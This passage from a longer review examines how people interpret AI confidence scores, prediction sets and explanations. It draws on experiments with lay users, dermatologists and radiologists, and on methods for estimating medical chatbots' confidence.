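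Here b is the person's general trust in the system, and w is how strongly they react to the score. The formula has the same form as Platt scaling, a statistical method for correcting a tool's scores, so the participants were in effect roughly making that correction in their heads. Before any feedback, they typically took a score of 50% to mean about 65%. After 50 trials with the overconfident system, b had fallen from 0.62 to −1.9, so they took the same score to mean about 13%.

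In the model, each outcome changes b by the surprise multiplied by a learning rate. Suppose a person thinks the system is 90% likely to be right. If it is wrong, the surprise is −0.9, and with the estimated rate of 0.46 for the overconfident version, b falls by 0.41. If it is right, the surprise is only 0.1, the rate is 0.29, and b rises by 0.03. It therefore takes about 14 confident successes to restore the general trust lost after one confident mistake.

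The reversed scale was much harder to learn. Li and Steyvers counted people as non-learners if their accuracy in the last 20 trials was 60% or less. Non-learners made up 44% of the reversed group and less than 15% of each of the other groups. Both learners and non-learners started out believing that a higher score was better. The learners eventually reversed this belief, while the non-learners stopped reacting to the score but did not learn to use it backwards.

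### Why the dots were easier than the photographs

The most important difference between the two sets of experiments is feedback. Participants in the dot experiment learnt 50 outcomes in about nine minutes, each immediately after its score. Participants in the first photograph experiment learnt none, and those in the second learnt ten. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder if the outcome comes late or not at all, but they did not test this.

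The scores in the dot experiment were also unusually informative. In the overconfident version, right answers typically scored about 88% and wrong ones about 50%. These scores overlapped so little (AUROC above 0.99) that an ideal observer could have correctly judged whether the system was right or wrong for 97% of its answers. Participants only had to discover that the dividing line was at about 75% rather than 50%. The two chatbots that read heart tracings gave right and wrong diagnoses average scores only one to two points apart, so participants could have learned almost nothing from scores like those about which answers to trust.

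The overconfidence was also easier to spot with the dots. The scores averaged nearly 70%, but the system was right only half the time. That gap was almost 20 points, compared with 10 for the photographs. Participants had no view of their own about the dots, so they could give the score their full attention.

An emergency physician is in a much worse position to learn. Suppose her X-ray tool gives effusions a 90% score when only 70% of them are real. Over 50 flags, she would expect 5 false alarms and get 15, which is too many to attribute to chance. But if she sees two such flags a week, she needs about six months to see 50. Some follow-up scans happen after her shift, on another ward, and some patients never have one. The manufacturer may also update the tool in the meantime, and then she has to start again.

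The outcomes she does learn may be a misleading sample. If she orders a CT scan only when she doubts the tool, she will see a disproportionate number of its mistakes and may end up trusting it too little. If she orders one only when she believes it, she will not count the false alarms she recognised herself. A hospital could help by regularly sending her a list of past flags with their scores and the patients' later diagnoses, including those of patients she did not scan, though some diagnoses will never be known.

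### Percentages, frequencies, labels and phrases

Few of these experiments compared forms of display, so it is hard to say which is best. A percentage is precise and lets the user compare the score with a threshold, such as the 80% above which it made sense to drain the hypothetical effusion at once. But people disagree about what a percentage means in practice. Fregosi and colleagues point out that earlier studies classed 75% as high confidence in one case and medium in another.

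People also don't take percentages at face value. Li and Steyvers' estimates imply that, before any feedback, a typical participant read a printed 90% as 89% but a printed 10% as about 29%. Low scores therefore worked less well as warnings. These initial readings varied greatly between people, so no single adjustment of the display would suit everyone.

A calibrated score describes how often a model is correct across a group of similar people. A frequency, such as "correct 8 times out of 10 on similar people", mentions that group, whereas "80% confident" sounds like a statement about one patient. Zhang and colleagues chose the frequency wording because earlier research suggested that people understand frequencies better than probabilities. They did not compare it with a percentage, so their experiment can't show how much the wording helped.

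Labels such as "high", "medium" and "low" are easy to read, which is why Fregosi and colleagues used them. But they leave out the number, so a physician who sees "high" can't tell whether the score is above or below 80%. The same word can also stand for very different risks, as "doubtful" did in the chest X-ray software mentioned earlier. Phrases have the same weakness, and chatbots often omit them, which can make wrong answers sound certain, according to UC Irvine (2025).

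Some displays give a probability for every possible answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared these displays with several alternatives. In one experiment, 100 people solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. Twenty worked alone, and four other groups of 20 received advice that was right in 60% of cases.

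| Display | Final accuracy | Corrected the system's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction with a probability for every answer | 60.5% | 37.5% |
| Prediction with a written explanation from a language model | Between 53.5% and 60.5% | 16.2% |

People working alone got 24.6% right, and the groups with advice got between 53.5% and 60.5%. The group shown probabilities scored highest, but the differences between the four kinds of advice could all be due to chance. The probabilities also came from a network built for such puzzles, while the explanations came from a language model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the display.

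The order changed when 80 other people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Those who read a language model's explanation got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the prediction and 47.0% for those who saw probabilities. Explanations can help when the user can follow the argument and find the flaw in it, which is possible with a verbal logic question but much harder with a visual pattern. Even with explanations, people left more than half of the system's errors uncorrected.

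Explanations may also make people surer without making them more accurate. Cohen and colleagues gave 27 people visual puzzles, then showed them an AI prediction, and then an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after the prediction and was 49% after the explanation. People's confidence in their own answers stayed flat after the prediction but rose after the explanation.

Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accurate decisions would have been under a simple rule that accepted the system's answer when its most probable answer was far enough ahead of the second, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, nine percentage points higher than the same participants achieved when they saw the same probabilities. The researchers devised the rule afterwards, so the gain might be smaller with new participants. But the result suggests that the probabilities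 contained useful information that people did not manage to use.

An alternative is to distort the score on purpose. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which users made better decisions when a system appeared more confident than it was, because people tend to make poor use of undistorted probabilities. This works only if the designer knows how users will react, and the dot experiment suggests that their reactions change with experience. Users may learn to discount the exaggeration, which removes its benefit, or may never learn of it and make a serious error by trusting the system. The distortion would also prevent anyone from checking the score against outcomes in the ordinary way.

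### Prediction sets in front of users

A prediction set shows uncertainty by its length. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of whether this helps people. The trial compared conformal prediction sets, which are longer for harder cases, with fixed-length lists that had the same coverage. People were more accurate with the conformal sets. Since coverage was equal, the benefit must have come from fitting the length to the case, which leaves fewer wrong options in easy cases and may alert people to difficult ones.

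A large online experiment on labelling images had more mixed results. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, compared prediction sets with the model's top answer and with a fixed number of its top answers. For easy images, people with prediction sets did no better than the others and sometimes did worse. The sets had some advantage for images unlike those the model had learnt from, particularly when the sets were short.

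The two results are compatible because a set of varying length can be better than a fixed list and still be no better than one good answer when the model is nearly always right. For the emergency physician, a set would make most sense in unusual cases, which are also the cases where the coverage guarantee is most likely to fail.

Prediction sets can also widen the differences in how accurately people decide about different groups, as Cresswell and other colleagues found in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2025). Giving each group its own threshold, so that coverage was equal, made these differences larger. Equal coverage requires longer sets for groups that are harder to predict, and longer sets help people less. The same could happen in medicine, since separate thresholds also made set lengths more unequal in Lu and colleagues' study of skin photographs. Cresswell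 and colleagues suggest making the sets equally long for all groups, which led to smaller differences in their experiments but gives up equal coverage.

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) make a more basic criticism in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*. Coverage is an average over cases, and it is unclear how someone making a single decision should use it. If the physician sees the list {effusion, oedema} and the words "90% coverage", there is no single correct next step. She might choose only from the list, or treat it as a hint and consider other diagnoses too.

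If a person always chooses from a list of possible diagnoses that contains the correct one in 90% of cases, she can't be right more than 90% of the time, even if she would have recognised some of the missing diagnoses herself. If she sometimes goes outside the list, she may recover those cases but will also reject some lists that contained the correct diagnosis. The 90% guarantee applies to the list before she reads it, so only an experiment can show how good her final decisions are.

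### What a display should and should not do

These results are enough to support some practical advice to anyone who designs or buys a display, though most of it still needs testing with the people who will use it:

- Show users what happened to earlier cases, next to the scores those cases had. Fifty immediate outcomes were enough for most people to correct an overconfident system, whereas people who saw no outcomes rarely knew that anything was wrong.
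- Correct a score that is too high before anyone sees it. Telling people that their system was overconfident made them reject more of its right answers and left their accuracy about the same.
- Keep the direction of the scale the same everywhere. If a high number means "probably right" in one product and "probably wrong" in the next, many users may never adapt, as 44% did not with the reversed scale.
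- Don't put "low confidence" on a prediction that is still more likely to be right than the user is. People with wrong answers mostly ignored correct suggestions that carried the lowest label. A frequency would at least let them compare the system's record with their own.
- Don't add a chart of uncertainty just to make a product look trustworthy. In the rent experiment, wide and two-peaked curves drew people towards the prediction as well.
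- Judge a display by the decisions people make with it. Ratings of usefulness depended mainly on how confident the system sounded, and explanations raised people's confidence in cases where they did not raise accuracy.
- Find out first whether users can improve on the low-scoring predictions. If they can't, as with the guesses about income, a score gives them nothing to act on, and it would be better to refer those cases to someone who can.

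## What clinicians and patients do with confidence scores in medical tasks

Physicians have two advantages over the people who guessed incomes or judged coloured dots: they have trained for the task, and they often know things about the patient that the model doesn't. They may therefore do better than the model on cases where its confidence is low, and confidence scores are most useful to people who can do that. Patients usually have neither advantage, although anyone can now photograph a mole and ask a tool such as Google Lens about it.

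Most of the medical experiments use pictures of skin, because doctors diagnose many skin conditions largely by eye and researchers can easily show the pictures online.

### Members of the public judging moles

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested the same four displays on members of the public and on physicians. The 623 members of the public each judged 12 photographs as showing either a melanoma or an ordinary mole. Half of the photographs showed melanomas. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right about ten and wrong about two for every participant.

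One group saw the AI's answer with its confidence score. The other three saw an explanation of the answer, which was either a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or a short text by GPT-4V, a language model that can read images. This is how many percentage points each display added to or took from participants' accuracy:

| Display | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
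|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence score | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Across all displays, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. A wrong answer from the AI lowered accuracy more than a right one raised it, but right answers were five times as common. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, the display with the confidence score would stop improving accuracy once the AI was right less than about 63% of the time.

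People who saw a confidence score still lost almost 15 points when the AI was wrong. The score may have prevented a larger loss or made the wrong answers more convincing. The experiment can't show which, because no group saw the AI's answer by itself.

The written explanations misled people more than the confidence score did, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. In one case, the AI called an unusual but harmless mole a melanoma, and the explanation cited the mole's mismatched halves as evidence. A reader without medical training had no easy way to see that this was poor evidence. When the AI was right, even explanations that dermatologists had rated poor were persuasive. However, the differences in overall accuracy between the four displays could be due to chance.

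Participants would have done even better, and been right 83% of the time, if they had accepted every answer. On average they relied on the AI too little, though they relied on it too much for the two images it got wrong.

The overall figures also don't show that almost all of the AI's benefit was fewer false alarms. Accuracy rose by 11 points for ordinary moles, which implies a gain of only about 1 point for melanomas. Fewer false alarms spare people worry and unnecessary appointments, but someone deciding whether to see a doctor could be harmed more by a missed melanoma.

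Xu and colleagues also classed participants as deferential to the AI if they never gave a correct final answer when it was wrong. These participants were less accurate before seeing any advice (65.8% compared with 72.5%). Xu and colleagues conclude that the users who most need help are also the easiest to mislead.

Part of that difference comes from how deference is defined. Someone who ignores the AI and gets half of all images right has a 25% chance of misjudging both images the AI got wrong, and would then count as deferential. For someone who gets 80% right, the chance is 4%. Less accurate people would therefore be overrepresented in the deferential group even if nobody had followed the AI.

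### Primary care physicians with a harder task

The 153 primary care physicians had practiced for an average of six years. They typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs. Most showed one of four conditions, including Lyme disease, that doctors tend to diagnose less accurately on dark skin. The AI was correct about 79% of the time.

The physicians' first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases without the AI and 33% with it. The share of cases in which any of their three diagnoses was right rose much more, from 16% to about 60%. Many physicians apparently added the AI's diagnosis to their list but didn't put it first. If they had always put it first, their first diagnosis would have been right in about 80% of cases.

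When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy barely changed with any of the displays. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that physicians resisted the AI's errors. Zewe writes in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians "caught AI errors".

The accuracy figures are weak evidence for this. If the physicians initially diagnosed only about one in nine of these images correctly, their accuracy could not have dropped by more than about 11 points, even if they had accepted every wrong answer. Switching from their own wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis would not have changed their accuracy. It would be better to count how often physicians adopted a wrong diagnosis after the AI suggested it.

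Because the two groups' tasks differed in difficulty, Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. After statistical adjustment, the share who were deferential was about 7 percentage points higher among the students than among the physicians. This comparison is fairer, but it uses the same definition of deference, which is even less suitable for a task this hard. A student who got images wrong because they had never heard of the disease would count as deferential, even if the AI had no influence on their answers.

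The physicians improved most with the answer and confidence score (25.8 points) and least with the written explanation (17.7 points). Zewe reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone, but the confidence interval for the difference runs from 21 points in favour of the answer and score to 4 points in favour of the explanation. The explanations seemed to help physicians judge their own answers. The correlation between how sure they were and how accurate they were was 0.49 with the explanations and 0.08 without AI. Among members of the public, the explanations weakened this correlation when the AI was wrong.

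*Nature Medicine* published the final version on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The figures that DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) quotes from it match the preprint's, including the 21.1-point loss among the public and the two figures for physicians.

The researchers had trained their AI to be about equally accurate on light and dark skin. With its help, the gap in accuracy between skin tones shrank from 3.3 to 1.7 points among the public and from 4.6 to 2.9 points among physicians. Xu and colleagues point out that the effect depends on the AI's quality. In an earlier experiment by Groh and colleagues, an AI that was right only 47% of the time widened the gap among primary care physicians.

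These findings all come from judgments of photographs. The physicians could not ask patients how long a rash had been there or whether they had recently had a tick bite, so they lacked one of the main advantages doctors have over a model.

### A randomised trial of a traffic light

The trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), compared advice with a confidence signal to advice without one. Seventy-two physicians who had received AI training each worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put a clinically significant error into three of the six recommendations.

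Physicians in the trial's treatment group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark as a general reminder. To warn them about particular cases, the trial also showed a numerical accuracy rating and a green-to-red traffic light for each recommendation, both based on the average rating from three language models of different families. Physicians in the control group saw only the recommendations.

Reviewers scored each physician's diagnostic reasoning against an expert marking scheme, without knowing which group the physician was in. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is some of the best evidence that a confidence signal can improve medical decisions, because the researchers assigned physicians to groups at random and measured their reasoning instead of their trust. However, the interval is wide and includes effects too small to matter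 much.

The trial doesn't show which part of the display helped. The traffic light seems the more likely cause of the improvement because participants could use it to identify which three recommendations were wrong, whereas the benchmark figure only describes ChatGPT's answers in general. Testing this would require a group that saw only the traffic light.

The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for three other language models to detect. These models may be worse at detecting the errors that ChatGPT makes by itself, because they may make the same ones, as Fang and colleagues' monitoring models sometimes did with brain scans.

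A red warning light would also be right less often in a clinic, where presumably far fewer than half of the recommendations contain a serious error. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half of 100 recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, it will turn red for 40 wrong recommendations and 5 right ones. If only 10 are wrong, it will turn red for 8 wrong recommendations and 9 right ones. A physician who found that most red lights were false alarms might start to ignore them.

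### Whether a low score makes clinicians more careful

A confidence score can help only if people treat a low one differently from a high one. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tested whether 116 clinicians did this. The clinicians judged magnified images of melanomas and moles, first without AI, then with an AI's diagnosis, and finally with a diagnosis, an explanation and an indication of how certain the AI was. They also rated how much they trusted each prediction.

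In the final phase, the clinicians' average trust was 6.95 for high-confidence predictions and 6.96 for low-confidence ones. Whether the AI agreed with them mattered far more. Across the two phases with AI, trust averaged 7.55 when it did and 4.80 when it didn't. The clinicians seem to have judged the AI mainly by their own diagnosis, which is reasonable if the diagnosis is good but leaves the confidence score with little influence.

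Trust ratings don't measure what clinicians decide, so these figures don't prove that the clinicians ignored the score. They may have looked more carefully at the uncertain cases while giving the same rating. Their confidence in their own diagnoses did differ very slightly, averaging 7.82 when the AI's confidence score was high and 7.69 when it was low.

The AI's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on melanomas and its accuracy on moles, was 81% on its test images. The clinicians' balanced accuracy rose from 66.2% without the AI to 72.3% with its diagnosis. Adding the explanation and the confidence score brought it to 73.2%, but this further gain could easily be due to chance.

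Their average trust rose by about 17.5%. They also agreed with 67.9% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 63% when they saw only the diagnosis. That increase could also be due to chance, but there was no sign that the extra information helped them spot errors. However, in a follow-up with 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% with only the AI's diagnosis to 82.7% with explanations added.

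Wang and colleagues tested a method that measures uncertainty by reconstructing the patient's data. Five medical experts each looked at nine images of blood cells, with the model's answer and an uncertainty score, and said how far they agreed with the answer. Six of the nine answers were wrong, and the experts agreed with them in 12 of 30 responses. Wang and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores are not enough to prevent over-reliance.

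But half of the wrong answers were chosen for their low uncertainty, so an expert who believed the score had good reason to accept them. The 12 responses combine both kinds of wrong answer, so they don't show how often experts ignored a high uncertainty score and how often the score was too low to warn them. The test also had no group without scores, and five people are too few for a reliable percentage.

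Some displays show where in an image a prediction is uncertain instead of giving one number. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model outlined infected areas on MRI scans of the spine. Nine physicians reviewed 30 cases, some with a coloured map of where the outline was uncertain and some without. The researchers had picked ten cases with good outlines, ten with middling ones and ten with poor ones. In five cases, the outline was obviously wrong.

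Duan and colleagues found that physicians' trust averaged 3.8 out of 5 with the map and 3.2 without it, and that physicians finished their reviews faster with the map. Neither result shows better judgement, because the overall averages would look the same if the map had merely reassured everybody. A physician who uses the map well should trust good outlines more and poor ones less, and may need extra time for the poor ones. The map marked the faulty area in 80% of the obvious failures, so it contained useful information, but the study measured ratings and time, not whether physicians corrected the outlines properly.

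Members of the public also had difficulty using such information. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed sets of 15 predictions about skin lesions to 418 people in the UK. Each prediction came with a melanoma score, a heat map and a separate reliability score, which was low if the image was unlike the model's training images. Every set included at least one missed melanoma and one false alarm. Participants rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy, and the best estimators earned a bonus.

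Participants' trust did not become better matched to the AI's performance over the 15 cases, which is understandable because, as in the first photograph experiment, nobody told them which predictions were right. Showing them good or bad examples beforehand made no clear difference. Warning them that blurring or rotating an image could change the prediction affected their ratings in some analyses but not others.

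Having two scores may also be confusing. In one case, the melanoma score was 98 and the reliability score was 11, meaning the model strongly favoured melanoma but the image was of an unfamiliar kind. A patient would have to understand that the 11 is a reason to doubt the 98, not a sign that melanoma is unlikely. Participants rated trust, trustworthiness and accuracy almost identically, so they may not have distinguished between these ideas. Ventura and colleagues did not ask participants to make a diagnosis or choose what to do next.

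### Good advice that experts do not use

Under-reliance was a larger problem than automation bias in a study of 223 dermatologists, although it generally gets less attention (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*). The dermatologists had about 15 years of experience on average. They rated 24 skin lesions on a scale from 0 ("definitely benign") to 100 ("definitely malignant"), then saw the AI's rating on the same scale and could revise their own. The researchers made the AI wrong about 5 of the 24 lesions and told participants it was 80% accurate.

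Their accuracy rose by only 1 percentage point, from about 64% to 65%. If they had adopted the AI's answer every time, it would have been 79%. The cases in which only one of the two was right show why they gained so little:

| First answer | AI's advice | Cases | Changed to match the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | 139 (10%) |
| Right | Wrong | 569 | 82 (14%) |

The dermatologists kept their own view in almost nine out of ten of these cases, although the AI was right in 71% of them. By this measure, they were no more likely to accept right advice than wrong advice. They did move slightly further along the scale towards right advice than towards wrong advice, but on average they moved only about a tenth of the way. Küper and colleagues counted answers between 41 and 60 as wrong, so a dermatologist who moved from "probably benign" to "unsure" was still counted as wrong.

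The researchers placed the AI's marker at random between 15 and 25 points from the end of the scale, so a marker at 83 was no more likely to be right than one at 77. Dermatologists who ignored these differences when choosing were correct to do so.

The overall accuracy of 80% was more useful, but to act on it the dermatologists also needed to know their own accuracy. Someone who believes she gets 90% of lesions right has no reason to follow a system that gets 80% right. The dermatologists learnt how the AI had done on each case only at the end. A hospital could show doctors their own record next to the tool's for the same kind of case.

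A doctor who takes an AI's probability seriously still has to combine it with her own estimate, which is hard to do well. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain finding, and a radiologist raises her estimate to 50% after looking at an X-ray. The software also gives 50%. If the two had used completely separate evidence, the combined probability would be 90%, because each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by nine. If both had relied on the same shadow in the image, the software would have added nothing and the probability would still be 50%. In practice, the answer lies somewhere in between, and the radiologist can't tell where from the software's score alone.

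In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) varied whether professional radiologists saw an AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. Seeing the history improved the radiologists' assessments, but seeing the AI's probabilities did not consistently do so. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and didn't account for the overlap between the two. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either the AI or a radiologist alone than to a radiologist with AI assistance, a conclusion that supports referral systems.

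### Why less expert users may gain more and be misled more

Less expert users tend to gain more from advice because they have more mistakes to correct. Suppose an AI is right about 80 of 100 lesions, and its errors are unrelated to the user's. Alone, a member of the public gets 60% right and a specialist gets 80%. If both follow the AI in a random half of the cases where they disagree with it, the member of the public improves to 70% on average, while the specialist stays at 80%.

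| | Mistakes the AI corrects | Right answers the AI spoils | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the public | 16 | 6 | +10 |
| Specialist | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The member of the public gains more, but the AI also leads her to change fewer right answers to wrong ones, because she had fewer right answers at the start. Low accuracy alone therefore doesn't explain why less expert users would be misled more; they must also defer to the AI more readily. If the member of the public follows the AI in three-quarters of disagreements and the specialist in a quarter, she changes 9 right answers to wrong ones and he changes 4. Her net gain rises to 15, while his stays at 0. Her readiness to defer explains both her larger gain and the larger number of errors she adopts from the AI.

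Xu and colleagues suggest a plausible reason why less expert users would defer to the AI more. In their account, a physician checks the AI's reasoning against a diagnosis already in mind, while a member of the public uses it to form an opinion in the first place and so has nothing to weigh a confident wrong answer against. This explanation fits the study's results for the public, but the study did not test it directly.

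There is better evidence that less experienced clinicians gain more from AI than that they are harmed more by it. Küper and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians of all levels benefited from AI, and those with little experience benefited most. Chanda and colleagues also found that clinicians with less experience of the magnifying technique gained most from the AI's diagnosis alone. Clinicians who rarely used the technique also lost the most accuracy when they were shown the explanation and confidence score.

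Küper and colleagues found that dermatologists with more experience relied on the AI slightly less, whether it was right or wrong. But those with up to five years of experience benefited no more from its help than those with more. The two groups were almost equally accurate without help, so years of practice may have been a poor measure of skill at this task. Tschandl and colleagues had earlier found that experienced clinicians can also be misled by AI.

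Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. They found that experienced clinicians may gain less from AI than others, but not consistently. Explanations could increase trust in wrong recommendations as well as right ones, and clinicians' existing attitudes to AI affected whether they accepted its advice. They recommend that future research focus on appropriate reliance instead of increasing trust in general.

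Asking less expert users for their own answer before they see the AI's might protect them. Xu and colleagues recommend this, particularly for clinicians, because an early suggestion can anchor judgement. In their experiment, showing the AI's answer first increased the share of deferential participants by 8 percentage points among the public, which could be due to chance, and by 19 points among physicians who saw written explanations. But the order made no clear difference to final accuracy in either group. The preprint's abstract says that seeing the AI's answer first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong. The abstract of the published version, in Stanford University's *All Publications*, says only that it "may lead to stronger anchoring bias".

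## Confidence from medical chatbots

If the seventy-year-old man had typed "I've been short of breath since this morning" into a chatbot at home before going to the hospital, he would have got several paragraphs of advice, probably without a confidence score, and no physician would have checked it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which one in six American adults consulted a chatbot about health at least once a month.

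### Why free text is harder to score

An X-ray tool chooses among a few fixed answers and gives each one a probability. A chatbot runs on a large language model, which builds its reply out of tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a probability for each possible next token. If the question is multiple choice, the probability of the token "B" can serve as a confidence score for answer B. In free text, the probabilities apply to the wording rather than the advice. "See a doctor today" and "get medical help before tonight" mean much the same, but the model divides the probability between them, so each can have a low probability even if the model almost always gives that advice.

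Some companies also do not release their models' token probabilities. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) excluded Claude and Gemini because neither provided them when the study began in 2024. According to *Just how sure are you?* (2026), token probabilities also become less reliable after a model is trained to fit its answers to human preferences. Patients using an ordinary chat window do not see these probabilities and can judge only from the answers.

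### Asking for a percentage

The simplest method is to ask the chatbot how confident it is on a scale from 0 to 100. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026), which compares 27 ways of estimating confidence in medical consultations, also describes asking the chatbot several times whether its own answer is true and using the share of "true" verdicts as the score.

When a medical chatbot gives its confidence as a percentage, the number is easy to understand, but the model generates it the same way as the rest of its reply. Unless a developer has trained the model to match its percentages to outcomes, the answers it labels "90%" may not be right nine times out of ten.

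*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested various prompts on small models that answered questions about medical images. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made little or no difference to calibration, and most other changes failed to improve it or made it worse. Calibration improved only when the prompt asked for several possible answers at once.

### Asking the same question ten times

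Chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, so the man could also ask his question repeatedly and see how much the answers agree. He would need to start a new conversation each time, because a chatbot's earlier replies influence its later ones.

Suppose a person gets ten differently worded replies from a chatbot to the same question. Seven mean "see a doctor today" and three mean "wait", so the agreement is 70%. Counting them requires first grouping the replies by meaning. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a common test that puts two replies in the same group if each implies the other. "See a doctor today" and "see a doctor today if it gets worse" would fail this test, since a person could follow the second and stay at home.

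Semantic entropy measures how widely the replies are spread over the groups:

entropy = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of replies in each group. For the man's ten replies, the entropy is −(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.3 log 0.3), or 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61. It would be 0 if all ten meant the same and 0.69 if they split five to five. Without the grouping, ten differently worded replies would have an entropy of log 10, or 2.30, even if they all recommended seeing a doctor.

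The full version of semantic entropy also uses token probabilities, but simply counting how many sampled answers share each meaning works when the chatbot's maker hides those probabilities. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) converts entropy into a confidence score that is 1 when entropy is zero and falls towards 0 as entropy rises.

These numbers measure how consistent the replies are, not the probability that the advice is right, and somebody would still have to check them against outcomes. They also don't account for the harm that each mistake would do. If seven replies had been "wait" and three "see a doctor today", the entropy would still be 0.61, but a man who is short of breath should see a doctor, because a missed emergency would do far more harm than an unnecessary visit. If he had asked only once, he would have had a 70%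 chance of seeing only "wait".

In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, confidence estimated from repeated answers was better calibrated than stated confidence but took more computation. Estimates from repeated answers can still be too high. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (November 2025) used agreement and entropy to estimate the confidence of o1, Gemini and DeepSeek models on medical reasoning questions, and found the models overconfident despite low accuracy.

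### Errors that a model repeats every time

If all ten replies are "wait" and the man has a clot in his lung, agreement is 100% and the entropy is zero, the same scores he would get if "wait" were good advice. Asking again shows him only whether the model's answers are consistent.

Tan and colleagues studied self-consistent errors with general science and trivia questions. They counted an error as self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples were all wrong in the same way. Semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones well when the errors varied between samples, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC was between 0.36 and 0.54, about the same as chance or worse.

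Entropy misses repeated errors almost by definition, since a repeated error has the lowest possible entropy. But these errors were also hard to detect by other means. When the researchers asked each model whether its answer was true and used the probability of "True" as the score, the AUROC was 0.67 to 0.85 for varying errors and 0.53 to 0.75 for repeated ones.

Larger models made far fewer errors that varied when a question was repeated, but about as many errors that stayed the same, or slightly more. As models improve, most of their remaining errors may therefore be ones that repeating the question cannot reveal. Tan and colleagues tested models from 2024 with up to 72 billion parameters, and it is unclear whether the pattern holds for the newest models.

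A second chatbot from another company is a better check. Llama 3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. If the two chatbots disagree, the patient knows that at least one is wrong, but not which. They may also agree on a wrong answer. Tan and colleagues suggest that widespread misconceptions in the training data may cause some repeated errors, and two companies could easily have trained their models on the same misconceptions.

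### Stated confidence on medical questions

In 2024, Bentegeac and colleagues gave nine models 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. The typical stated confidence ranged from 90 for Llama 3.1-70b to 100 for GPT-3.5, which got only about 60% of its answers right. GPT-3.5's confidence was at least 98 for 95% of its right answers and 91% of its wrong ones, so it was almost useless for spotting wrong answers.

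GPT-4o did best, with 89% of answers right and an AUROC of 0.70 for stated confidence, but its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.87. When the token probability was above the best cut-off, 98% of answers were right, compared with 66% below it. Token probabilities did better than stated confidence for all nine models.

However, *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA* (2026) cites an earlier finding, by Tian and colleagues in 2023, that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities for ChatGPT and GPT-4, reducing calibration error by up to half. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the 2023 finding was about general questions and measured calibration rather than discrimination. The later study is more relevant to medical questions.

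More recent models look better calibrated. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked six models 100 exam questions in each of 20 medical specialties and had them rate their certainty from 0 to 100 after each answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 6.0 points |
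| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 6.3 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 9.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 9.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 12.7 points |

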